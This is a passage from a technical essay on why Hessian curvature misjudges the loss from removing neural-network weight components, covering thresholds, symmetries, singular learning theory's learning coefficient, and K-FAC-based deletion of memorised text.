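With many inputs, some are closer to the threshold than others. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 4/3, the smallest inputs are exactly at the threshold and the loss is t³/(9(1 − t)) for t up to 0.75. The loss is 0.0001 a tenth of the way to removal and 0.03 halfway, while complete removal gives a loss of 1. For small t, the loss grows as t³ because the share of inputs that cross the threshold grows in proportion to t and their squared error grows as t². The power can be odd because the loss rises on only one side, and increasing the weights leaves it at zero.

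Software that differentiates a network one input at a time misses these crossings. Arjevani gives the example ReLU(x − w), with x standard normal. For any single input, the second derivative with respect to w is zero almost everywhere, but the output averaged over all inputs has a second derivative of 0.40 at w = 0. This error does not affect the behavioural Hessian at θ*, which depends only on first derivatives of the outputs. The quartic term ¼·mean‖q‖² uses second derivatives, so in a ReLU network its computed value omits the contribution of inputs that cross a threshold.

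Smooth activation functions replace these zeros with tiny numbers. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At x = 1, the neuron GELU(3x − 8) has an input of −5 and an output of about −0.0000014. The bias of −8 keeps the neuron off. Removing it raises the input to 3 and the output to about 3, for a loss of about 9. The quadratic estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the quartic term about 10⁻⁶. The quartic term overtakes the quadratic one early in the removal, as the crossover formula predicts, but both are far smaller than the actual loss.

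The softmax inside an attention head, which turns scores into attention weights that add up to 1, can saturate too. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, its output is the attention weight on the first, and the first token's score is higher by 20. The attention weight is then 1 to within about two parts in a billion. Removing the weights that compute the scores makes the scores equal, so the attention splits evenly and the loss is 0.25. The quadratic estimate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. This estimate shrinks as the head's choice becomes more decisive, so its scoring weights seem to matter less.

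### Weights that read unused directions

For some weights, the second derivative is zero and the loss stays the same however much the weight changes. If a layer's activations have zero mean and zero variance along some direction, a weight that reads that direction always multiplies zero. Changing it doesn't affect the next layer's input, so nothing changes in later layers either.

Bushnaq and colleagues count these directions. Each linear dependence among a layer's activations gives one flat direction for every neuron in the next layer. If a layer of 100 neurons has activations that span only 90 dimensions and feeds 200 neurons, the loss is exactly flat along 2,000 directions and every combination of them. The two weights with identical inputs at the start of the first section are the smallest case.

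The guarantee covers only the inputs in the dataset, since a new kind of input might produce activity along the unused direction. Weight decay reduces this risk. The data loss has zero gradient with respect to these weights, so the penalty shrinks them towards zero and eventually leaves little to remove.

Activations in real networks are rarely confined to a subspace exactly, but if they nearly are, removing the weights that read the remaining directions raises the loss only slightly in most cases. If the typical size of the activation along a direction is 0.001 and the weights reading it have length 3, removing them changes the next layer's input by about 0.003. The quadratic estimate is then reliable unless the rest of the network is extremely sensitive to that input. But removing a weight that writes into a direction to which later layers do not respond can change the signal by a large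 amount, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can raise the loss along such directions.

### Weakly broken symmetries and the bulk near zero

Kühn and Rosenow trace the bulk of eigenvalues near zero to symmetries of the corresponding linear network, which is the same network without its nonlinearities. A linear network has many exact symmetries, such as the moves built from the matrix A above. A nonlinearity breaks most of them only weakly, so directions that were flat in the linear network have a small curvature.

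They tested this in a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and 460 weights. Its activation function, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative inputs by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU network at ε = 1. They computed the Hessian at weights that reproduce the target outputs exactly, where it equals the behavioural Hessian up to a constant factor. At ε = 0, 400 eigenvalues are zero. As ε grows, 20 of them stay at zero because rescaling a neuron remains an exact symmetry. Three join the large eigenvalues, and the other 377 grow in proportion to ε² almost up to ε = 1.

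The quadratic estimate is mean‖JΔ‖². Along a symmetry direction, JΔ is zero in the linear network and, to leading order, proportional to ε in the nonlinear one, so the estimate scales as ε².

Weakening the nonlinearity shrinks JΔ but does not straighten the valley, so q stays about the same and the crossover distance, t_c = 2‖JΔ‖/‖q‖, shrinks with ε. The quadratic estimate can then fail early in a removal. In the earlier example, f = abx with a = 2 and b = 0.5, adding a second output, 0.1ax, breaks the symmetry slightly. The quadratic estimate for the same component c rises from zero to 0.031, but the real loss is 0.637, about 20 times higher. The quartic term exceeds the quadratic term after 23% of the removal. With a second output of 0.01ax, it would do so after 2.3%. Where the valley is straight, as in the case A² = 0, q shrinks along with JΔ and the estimate need not fail early.

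How strongly ReLU breaks a symmetry depends on which neurons switch on together. Bushnaq and colleagues show that neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs act as a small linear network. A group of n such neurons has n² free directions, while n unrelated neurons have only n. A layer of 128 neurons therefore has 128 free directions if no two neurons match, 1,024 if they form groups of eight, and 16,384 if they all match.

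For a trained network, Kühn and Rosenow used the CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned above, which has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 410,880 weights. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions dominated. For the linear version of this network, they expected 900 directions of high curvature and 409,980 that are flat or nearly so. They then computed the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the highest curvature in the ReLU network and measured what fraction of each lay in the linear network's flat subspace. Among the top 900, the fraction was close to zero for all but nine outliers, whereas it would be 0.998 for a random vector.

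This is strong evidence that the steep directions of the two networks coincide. It is weaker evidence about the bulk, because the flat subspace has 99.8% of the dimensions of weight space and almost any other vector would lie mostly inside it. The match was also looser in a student–teacher network with an additional layer, where the steepest eigenvectors had a share of about 0.2 in the flat subspace. A small convolutional network is a stricter test because it had only 11 approximate symmetry directions among 201 weights, so a random vector would have a share of about 0.055. The 11 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues had shares close to 1.

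Exact symmetries contribute very little to the bulk of the ReLU classifier's Hessian spectrum. Rescaling its 256 hidden neurons and shifting all its output scores together give 384 directions, under 0.1% of its weights. Arjevani finds that exact continuous symmetries generally account for a vanishing fraction of the zero eigenvalues in the networks he studies. He attributes the bulk to hidden symmetries of the Hessian itself, many of which do not come from any symmetry of the weights. A symmetry of the Hessian constrains second derivatives at one point, so by itself it gives no information about the loss after weights are removed.

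Kühn and Rosenow's count for the linear version of the classifier shows how common each structure is there:

| Origin of the flat direction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights that read an unused input direction and write where later layers ignore it | 350,336 | 85.5% |
| Products of adjacent weight matrices | 32,768 | 8.0% |
| Input directions with little variance | 26,748 | 6.5% |
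| Shifting all output scores together | 128 | 0.03% |

Most of the directions are in the first row. In the linear network they are exactly flat, because the later layers cancel the effect of the weight changes. In the ReLU network the cancellation is imperfect, because different inputs activate different neurons and a large change to the weights can push neurons across their thresholds.

But a removal that projects out the flat part of the weights would not touch these directions. They all involve input directions that the first weight matrix maps to zero, so the trained weights have no component along them. Such a removal takes away weight components that lie almost entirely along the products of adjacent matrices and the low-variance inputs. For the low-variance inputs, the quadratic estimate should be fairly reliable, because the inputs limit how much the signal can change. For the products,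 the increase in loss depends on how unequal the adjacent layers are, and this network's weight decay was probably too weak to even them out.

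## What singular learning theory measures beyond the Hessian

In a direction where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the loss may stay constant or grow with the fourth power of the distance. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, can distinguish these cases by measuring the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum. That volume depends on the higher-order terms of the loss as well as the second derivatives.

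### Volume, λ and the free energy

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different functions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. To apply the theory to the behavioural loss, we treat the network's outputs as the means of Gaussian distributions with a fixed variance σ². The Fisher information matrix at θ* is then the mean of JᵀJ divided by σ², so the degenerate directions are its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. The KL divergence between the original and the changed network is L/(2σ²).

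Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near θ* whose loss is below ε. In a regular model with d weights, these weights fill an ellipsoid whose axes all shrink like √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe proved a more general law for analytic losses, which equal their Taylor series near every point:

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. When m = 1, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the volume 100^λ times smaller. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced a local version that counts only the weights in a small ball around one minimum. They also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the error is halved, once the error is small.

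In Bayesian statistics, λ sets the penalty for complexity. The free energy of a model on n data points is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ,

where Lₙ is the average training loss (a negative log-likelihood) and φ is the prior density over weights. A lower free energy means that the model, averaged over its weights, gives the data a higher probability. For large n,

Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(θ*) + λ·log n.

The second term comes from the volume V(1/n). Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, so the integral is roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(θ*)) times V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ). In a regular model, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. In a singular model, 2λ replaces the parameter count. If basin A has a training loss 0.001 lower than basin B but a λ 10 higher, basin B, the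 more degenerate one, has the lower free energy until n reaches about 117,000.

### Five small losses

If every direction were either quadratic or exactly flat, λ would be half the rank of the Hessian. The table compares λ with half the rank at the points where these losses are zero (for x²y², at the origin).

| Loss | Hessian rank | Half the rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
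| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (xy − 1)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For x² + y⁴, substituting x = ε^(1/2)·u and y = ε^(1/4)·v turns the condition x² + y⁴ < ε into u² + v⁴ < 1. That region has a fixed area, so V(ε) is a constant times ε^(3/4).

For x²y², the condition is |xy| < √ε. Write s = √ε and keep both weights between −1 and 1. The area is

4·(s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/x) dx) = 4s·(1 + log 1/s) = 2√ε·(2 + log 1/ε),

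so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the long arms of the cross, where one weight is near zero and the other can take any value.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for computing the learning coefficient λ of any polynomial in two variables. The algorithm builds on a graphical rule in which each term xⁱyʲ is plotted as a point (i, j), together with the quadrant above and to the right of it. If the diagonal enters the convex hull of these quadrants at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ, provided the polynomial is in suitable coordinates. The rule gives δ = 4/3 for x² + y⁴ and δ = 2 for x²y², in agreement with the table. For the loss (xy − 1)² around the point (1, 1), applying the rule directly gives λ = 1, which is wrong because the coordinates are unsuitable. With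 u = xy − 1 as a coordinate, the loss is u² and the rule gives the correct value, λ = 1/2.

The last two rows describe the same network, a product of two weights, with targets of 0 and 1. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) study the matrix version in an attention head. The head's scores depend on its query and key matrices A and B, each with d rows and k columns, only through the product ABᵀ. If the target product has full rank k, and the data can distinguish all small changes to it, then λ = (2dk − k²)/2. This is half of what remains after subtracting k² free directions from the 2dk weights, and d = k = 1 gives the 1/2 in the last row. If the target has a lower rank r, the Hessian has rank r(2d − r), and the part of the product that would raise the rank enters the loss only at fourth order. Varadarajan and colleagues note that a first-order analysis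 does not determine λ in this case, and x²y² is the smallest example.

### Bounds from the Hessian rank

The Hessian still limits λ from both sides. For a minimum with d weights and Hessian rank r,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound was already known. The upper bound comes from *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), an informal post that proves it with the Bayesian integral above. The argument is shorter when written in terms of volume.

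Let u be the part of a displacement along the r directions with curvature, and v the part along the degenerate directions. The quadratic terms of the loss contain only u. Cubic terms in v alone vanish, because at a minimum the leading power in any direction is even. Mixed terms such as u·v² can remain, but this one is at most (u² + v⁴)/2. Close to the minimum, the loss is therefore at most K·(‖u‖² + ‖v‖⁴) for some constant K. Every displacement with ‖u‖ below √(ε/2K) and ‖v‖ below (ε/2K)^(1/4) has a loss below ε, and together they fill a volume proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4). V(ε) is at least this large, so its exponent is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4.

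The first version of the post had a three in the denominator instead of the current four. Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement, which uses the fact that the cubic terms vanish. If all third- and fourth-order terms involving v vanish, the same reasoning gives a six.

A commenter on the post sketches a proof of the lower bound. A smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of r squares plus a function of the other coordinates. The learning coefficients of these two parts add, and the squares contribute r/2.

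In the table, the first four losses reach the upper bound and (xy − 1)² reaches the lower one. The bounds are close together only if the Hessian has few zero eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow's small linear network had 460 weights and 400 zero eigenvalues, so λ had to be between 30 and 130. It is exactly 30, because the product of the two weight matrices has 60 entries and small weight changes can produce any small change in those entries. A network with the same number of weights and 400 independent quartic directions would have the same Hessian rank, but its λ would be 130.

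### What λ leaves out of an ablation

λ shows that a zero eigenvalue need not mean freedom to move. An exactly flat direction adds nothing to λ, while an independent quartic direction adds 1/4. If the theory also explained why the Hessian misjudges ablations, λ should tell us something about their cost. It fails to do so even in very simple cases.

For a loss of κw⁴, the low-loss volume is 2(ε/κ)^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 for every κ. Yet removing a weight of size 1 raises the loss by a millionth if κ = 10⁻⁶ and by a million if κ = 10⁶. λ can even rank two directions in the opposite order from the damage their removal does. The loss 100·w⁴ has λ = 1/4 and so appears more degenerate than 0.0001·w², which has λ = 1/2, but removing a weight of size 1 raises the loss a million times more in the first case.

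λ also describes the limit of vanishing loss, and an ablation moves a finite distance. In the previous section, removing the bias of a GELU neuron cost billions of times more than the quadratic estimate. If only that bias can vary, λ is 1/2, the same as for any ordinary weight, because the second derivative is tiny but not zero. The ReLU example with a threshold has the opposite problem. Its loss is exactly zero in a whole neighbourhood of the trained weights, so λ is 0, and removing both weights costs 1. (ReLU losses are not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not cover them in general, but the volume is still well defined.)

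For the valley (xy − 1)², the learning coefficient λ is half the rank of the Hessian, exactly as for a quadratic loss with one flat direction. But the loss is quartic along the straight tangent, as the previous section showed. λ does not reflect this growth because the weights can follow the curve xy = 1 without increasing the loss, and the volume that determines λ includes the whole neighbourhood of the curve.

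Better estimates of λ cannot fix this. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. They count this as an advantage, since rescaling a ReLU neuron should not change a network's complexity. For positive weights, we can replace x and y with u = xy − 1 and s = log(x/y). The loss is then u², so moving in a straight line along s never changes it. The same network, with the same λ, therefore has a flat direction in the new coordinates, but the loss grows quartically along the corresponding direction in the original ones. An ablation subtracts a vector in the original coordinates, so its effect on the loss depends on information that no coordinate-free quantity can contain.

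The same thing happens in networks with nonlinearities. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives λ for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. With K neurons, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2 if K is not too large. The formula subtracts one from each neuron's d + p weights because the neuron allows the same kind of rescaling as a ReLU neuron. This rescaling adds nothing to λ, but removing the weights' component along its tangent still changes the network's outputs.

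### λ at a finite loss scale

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a change that addresses the vanishing-loss problem. They had a different motive: they regard a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise, and want to treat two networks as equivalent if they differ only by the noise. A small modular-arithmetic transformer, for example, contains parts whose removal improves its loss. So they leave out the limit and define the learning coefficient at a loss scale ε as

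λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε),

the slope of log V against log ε at that scale. They call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count.

Their example, L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, can be worked out exactly. The weights with loss below ε form an interval from −w to w, where c²w² + w⁴ = ε, and its length is V(ε) = 2w. Differentiating gives

λ(ε) = ½ · (c² + w²)/(c² + 2w²).

This is 1/2 for w much smaller than c, 1/3 at the crossover w = c, and close to 1/4 for w much larger than c. For c = 0.1:

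| Loss scale ε | Half-width w | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000101 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 0.009 | 0.3 | 0.263 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.251 |

(Bushnaq and colleagues print the volume at small ε as 2√ε/c². The condition c²w² < ε gives 2√ε/c, with the same exponent.)

So λ(ε) reveals the crossover that the limit hides. If we know that an ablation is likely to raise the loss by about 1, then λ(1) ≈ 1/4 indicates that a quartic term governs the loss at that scale. But we can't use λ(ε) to predict the increase, because we need the increase to choose ε. The effective parameter count also falls from 1 to 1/2 over the same range in which the quadratic estimate becomes far too low, so taking a low count to mean that the weight matters less would again underestimate the effect of removing it.

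In a model with a single weight of size w, removing that weight raises the loss by less than ε if w is less than half of V(ε). With many weights, V(ε) no longer gives such a bound, because it combines all directions and an ablation moves along only one.

Measuring λ at a finite loss scale doesn't reveal the curved valley either. For (xy − 1)², with both weights between 0 and 3, the λ(ε) calculated from the area with loss below ε rises from 0.50 at very small losses to about 0.57 at a loss of 0.61, the loss from removing the tangent component at weights (2, 0.5). λ(ε) never moves towards 1/4 over this range.

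Choosing ε remains an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that for networks trained from several random seeds, the variance between seeds could set its scale.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it. Lau and colleagues draw weights θ from the density proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²), with β = 1/log n,

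and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(θ) over the samples − Lₙ(θ*)).

The γ term keeps the samples near θ*. The estimate is small if random nearby weights have almost the same loss as θ*.

A loss with one weight shows why the average gives the exponent. Let L = κw²ᵏ and N = nβ. Integration by parts shows that the average of N·L under the density proportional to exp(−N·L) is exactly 1/(2k), which is λ. The coefficient κ cancels, so the estimator leaves out the information about size needed to predict the effect of an ablation.

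At finite n, the estimator behaves more like λ(ε) than like λ. For c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, λ is 1/2. If we ignore the γ term and sample perfectly, the expected estimate is 0.27 for n = 1,000, 0.36 for n = 100,000 and 0.50 for n = 1 billion. For x²y², with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is also 1/2, but the expected estimate is about 0.41 at N = 10,000 because the effect of the logarithm in the volume shrinks slowly as N grows.

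Lau and colleagues sample from the density with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, adds a pull back towards θ* and adds Gaussian noise, so it takes about as much computation as a training step. They discard the samples drawn before the loss levels off, which in their experiments were the first 90% of each run.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for λ. They generated networks with 2 to 40 layers and about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and report 545 estimates. The estimates closely follow the exact values across the whole range, including at weights found by training. Some sampling runs diverged, and only 54 estimates come from the largest size class. The formula gives the smallest λ over all minima, but the estimates come from one random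 minimum per network. They expect λ to differ little between minima but are not certain.

The test covers the products of weight matrices that cause problems for ablations, but not thresholds or saturation. For ResNet18 no exact value exists, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a setting. The estimator needs tuning. Too small a step keeps the sampler from reaching equilibrium and makes the estimate too low, while too large a step can make the estimate too high or cause the run to diverge. A strong pull towards θ* hides the effect of the loss's shape. The estimate can be negative if θ* is not near a minimum, because the samples can move to lower losses.

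*From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers for estimating λ on deep linear networks where λ is known, and found that those with adaptive step sizes, such as the RMSProp and Adam versions of SGLD, estimated it best. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD has no theoretical guarantee of convergence here, and offer their exact values of λ as a way to calibrate it.

Error in the baseline Lₙ(θ*) also shifts λ̂. With n = 1 million, nβ is about 72,000, so a baseline error of 0.00001 shifts λ̂ by 0.7. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) addresses this by using the variance of the sampled loss, which a constant offset does not change. Its test cases include u² and u²v² with a hidden offset and added noise. The behavioural loss avoids this error because its baseline is exactly zero.

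### Reading the order from Fisher rates

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proposes a method that needs no sampling. We move a distance t from the minimum along a unit vector Δ and measure the Fisher information along Δ at the new point. In the notation used above, with unit noise variance, this is

F(t) = mean‖J(θ* + tΔ)·Δ‖².

If the k-th derivative of the outputs is the first nonzero one, the loss grows as t²ᵏ and F(t) as t^(2(k−1)). The slope of log F against log t is therefore 0 for an ordinary direction, 2 for a quartic one and 4 for a sixth-power one. Shirodkar calls a direction dead if F is zero along it at the minimum, and shows that a dead direction with a smooth set of minima across it contributes 1/(2k) to λ.

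For c²w² + w⁴, F(w) is c² + 4w². Its log-log slope is close to 0 well below w = c and close to 2 well above it, so it shows the same crossover as λ(ε).

Unlike λ, this method retains the coefficient, so F(t) can estimate how much a move raises the loss, at least while the leading term dominates. Shirodkar derives the ratio between the Fisher information and the KL divergence near the minimum. For the behavioural loss, this gives L ≈ t²·F(t)/k². If the loss is κw⁴, then F is 4κw² and k is 2, so the formula returns κw⁴. The estimate would still miss a threshold beyond the point where we measure F.

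Curved valleys complicate the link to λ. Shirodkar observes that a straight line tangent to a curved set of minima leaves the set and so has finite order. At (1, 1) on the valley xy = 1, this order is 2. Adding 1/4 for it would give λ = 3/4, but the true value is 1/2. The order along a straight line is the right quantity for an ablation, but it contributes to λ only if the line crosses the set of minima. At a crossing such as x²y², the diagonal also has order 2, and the method has to treat each arm of the cross separately to recover λ = 1/2.

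Shirodkar extends the reading to individual layers through K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block of the Fisher matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average outer product of the layer's input activations, and G is the average outer product of the gradients at the layer's output. Each eigenvalue of the approximated block is the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of G.

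Suppose one hidden unit per layer goes unused in a chain of L linear layers, and all the weights along that path have size t. The signal reaching layer ℓ has passed through ℓ − 1 of these weights, so the smallest eigenvalue of A scales as t^(2(ℓ−1)). The gradient has passed back through the L − ℓ later layers, so the smallest eigenvalue of G scales as t^(2(L−ℓ)). Their product scales as t^(2(L−1)) in every layer, which corresponds to k = L. The decay comes entirely from G in the first layer and entirely from A in the last.

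K-FAC drops the blocks between layers, which contain the information about symmetries that trade weight between adjacent layers. Its per-layer estimates therefore miss the directions responsible for the valley xy = 1.

The method also depends on controlling the approach to the minimum. When Shirodkar set the distance by hand, the measured slopes matched the predicted ones to three decimal places. During actual training, the remaining errors shrink as the network fits the data, so all the eigenvalues of G shrink together in pipelines that compute G from those errors. With squared error, this can produce a clean power law with the wrong exponent, so a good fit does not show that the slope is right. The predictions for training paths also do not hold for the standard Adam optimiser.

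### Does training settle at degenerate points?

The Bayesian free energy favours minima with a low λ. If training also favours them, networks will tend to end up where the Hessian has many zero eigenvalues, and misleading zeros will be common. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not sample from a Bayesian posterior, so this may not hold for training.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post, reports experiments on models with one or two weights that multiply the input by a polynomial P(w) and are fit to noisy data. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient from a single example is proportional to its noise times P′(w). At a degenerate point P′(w) is zero, so the gradient is zero even on a noisy batch, and the weights stop moving.

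In a one-dimensional simulation with a steep minimum next to a degenerate one, all trajectories eventually escaped to the degenerate minimum if the step size was large and the steep minimum was sharp enough. When both minima were degenerate, no trajectory escaped from the less degenerate one during the simulation, although the posterior concentrated on the more degenerate one.

In two dimensions, the loss was zero along a line, with one point on it more degenerate than the rest. If the loss was quadratic across the line, noise pushed the weights off it, and the gradient there moved them towards the more degenerate point, so they zigzagged along the line and converged to that point. If the loss was degenerate across the line as well, the weights stopped wherever they first came close to the line. SGD therefore moves towards degenerate points as long as noise still affects the weights, and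 otherwise gets stuck at them.

The redundant paths of the previous section have the loss (1 − a)²(1 − b)², which is also quadratic across each line of minima and fully degenerate at the crossing (1, 1). With noisy labels, the same zigzag mechanism would move the weights towards the crossing, so training may end up near such points more often than their rarity suggests. The experiments do not test this, and they provide little evidence about how fast the drift would be in a network with millions of weights, where weight decay pulls in the opposite direction.

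The evidence for larger networks comes from estimates of λ. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, the estimates for ResNet18 were at most several thousand, while half its parameter count is about 5.6 million. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Estimates for a two-layer attention-only transformer were also far below its parameter count of about 3.4 million, and they were stable across ten training runs. Even allowing for large estimation errors, these networks are much closer to fully degenerate than to regular.

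Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of two transformers, a language model and a model that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. They used changes in the estimate to divide training into periods. Most of these periods coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour, and the researchers describe this as suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked. The estimates come from the training loss and give one number for the whole network, so they show that degeneracy changes as the network learns, but not which weights are degenerate or what removing them would do.

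Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. In their squaring networks, trained on modular addition, the solutions that generalise have a lower λ than those that memorise, and estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation. They use singular learning theory to study the preference for low λ, but not the time SGD takes to reach it.

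## Removing low-curvature components in the K-FAC basis

In 2025, Jack Merullo and three colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, scored the weight components of language models by curvature, using K-FAC's activation matrix A and gradient matrix G. They deleted the components with the least curvature to remove memorised text. Because the edit removes these components completely, it depends heavily on whether low-curvature components are safe to remove. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains the method for general readers.

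### From activations and gradients to a ranking

A weight matrix W turns an input activation a into an output z = Wa. The method runs the network on a random sample of its training text and records, for each token, a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to z. The loss compares the network's prediction with a token sampled from that prediction rather than the real next token, so the average outer product of the weight gradients is the Fisher matrix, which is the Hessian of the KL divergence from the original network.

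For unit vectors u and v, the exact curvature along the matrix uvᵀ, which reads the input along v and writes along u, is

mean[(u·g)² · (v·a)²].

K-FAC replaces the exact curvature, mean[(u·g)²(v·a)²], with mean[(u·g)²] · mean[(v·a)²], as if the sizes of g and a were independent across tokens. It computes the two means from the factors G = mean of ggᵀ and A = mean of aaᵀ. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the exact curvature block would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have 137 million.

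*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) separates K-FAC into three approximations. K-FAC replaces the Hessian with its Gauss–Newton part, ignores the blocks between layers, and assumes that activations and gradients are independent. The first introduces no error for the behavioural loss, because the Hessian equals its Gauss–Newton part at θ*, but the other two are still approximations.

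The next step is to find the eigenvectors of both factors. Let A have eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues αⱼ, and G have eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues γᵢ. We can write the weight matrix as

W = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, with wᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each term is a component in the sense used so far, and there are as many terms as weights in W. K-FAC assigns the pair (i, j) a curvature of γᵢαⱼ. The method sorts the pairs by this product, keeps the largest until their sum reaches a chosen share of the total, sets every other wᵢⱼ to zero and rebuilds the matrix. If α = (7, 2, 1) and γ = (6, 4), for example, the products are 42, 28, 12, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 100. With a threshold of 60%, the method keeps the pairs with products 42 and 28 and deletes the other four.

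This ranking does not depend on the size of wᵢⱼ, although the predicted increase in loss from removing a component is ½wᵢⱼ²γᵢαⱼ. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a plan for reproducing the method, proposes including the size of wᵢⱼ but reports no measurements.

### Zeros of A and zeros of G

The product γᵢαⱼ is zero when either αⱼ or γᵢ is zero. The exact curvature is then zero too, because one of the two squared terms is zero on every token. But the effect of fully removing the component depends on which factor is zero.

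If αⱼ, the mean of (vⱼ·a)² over the sample, is zero, then no token in the sample has any activation along vⱼ. Removing the component changes the layer's output by −wᵢⱼuᵢ(vⱼ·a), which is zero for these tokens however large wᵢⱼ is. Weights that act only on unused input directions are therefore safe to remove as long as the layer's inputs stay the same.

When αⱼ is small but not zero, A still tells us exactly how much the layer's output will change. For any set of removed pairs,

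mean‖change in z‖² = Σ wᵢⱼ²αⱼ, summed over the removed pairs.

The cross terms vanish because the product of activations along different eigenvectors of A has mean zero over the sample. The formula does not assume a small step. For example, if αⱼ = 0.0001 and wᵢⱼ = 3, removing that pair changes z by 0.03 in root-mean-square terms, and only how the rest of the network responds to that change is uncertain.

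Suppose γᵢ is zero and αⱼ is not. Then, on every token, a small change in z along uᵢ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged to first order. All pairs that share this uᵢ have a product of zero, so the edit deletes all of them and removes the layer's whole signal along uᵢ. That signal can be large, since G doesn't measure its size, and the derivative, which is zero at the current activations, may not stay zero over such a large change. As the section on network structures showed, γᵢ can be zero because a later neuron is far past its threshold or because the network has a redundant path.

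Near-certain predictions also produce low curvature. When a network gives the next token a probability of 0.9999, a token sampled from its prediction almost always matches the top choice, and the gradient is then close to zero. Suppose there is one alternative token, and removing a component makes the two tokens equally likely. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 0.004, but the real divergence is 0.69, about 160 times higher. A memorised passage that a model recites with near certainty therefore contributes little to G along the directions that support the recitation.

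When G has a zero eigenvalue γᵢ, the signal along its eigenvector uᵢ can be removed safely, whatever its size, if every later matrix applied to z maps uᵢ to zero. Checking this requires the later weights, because γᵢ is zero whether or not removal is safe.

*AI Engram* (2026), which describes a method for locating memory traces in weights, takes G to be a multiple of the identity matrix. This treats all output directions as equally important, so the method measures a weight change only by its effect on the layer's output. The method therefore avoids removing components that matter just because the actual G is zero in their output directions, but it also misses components that are safe to remove for that reason.

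### Editing several matrices at once

Both arguments above concern changes to a single matrix, with the rest of the network held fixed. In their main language-model experiment, however, Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. The argument below is based on the architecture rather than on measurements of their edit.

In each of these layers, a block called the MLP processes every token's activation x separately. It computes

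D(σ(Px) ⊙ Ux),

where P is the gate projection, U the up projection, D the down projection, σ an activation function and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. The edit changes P and U. Both read the same x, so they have the same A, and a direction that x never enters is harmless for both at once. In layer 23 this guarantee survives the joint edit, because all earlier layers are unchanged. In layers 24 and 25 it does not, because the edits below change x, and the new activations may enter directions that were empty when the method computed A. The deleted weights might have amplified that disturbance or corrected it, so the effect could go either way. When the edited model writes several tokens in a row, even layer 23 can receive new inputs, since the model reads its own altered text.

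The zeros of G have a problem within a single layer. One neuron's output is the product of its gate value s = σ(Px) and its up signal r = Ux. If the edit changes them by δs and δr, the output changes by

r·δs + s·δr + δs·δr.

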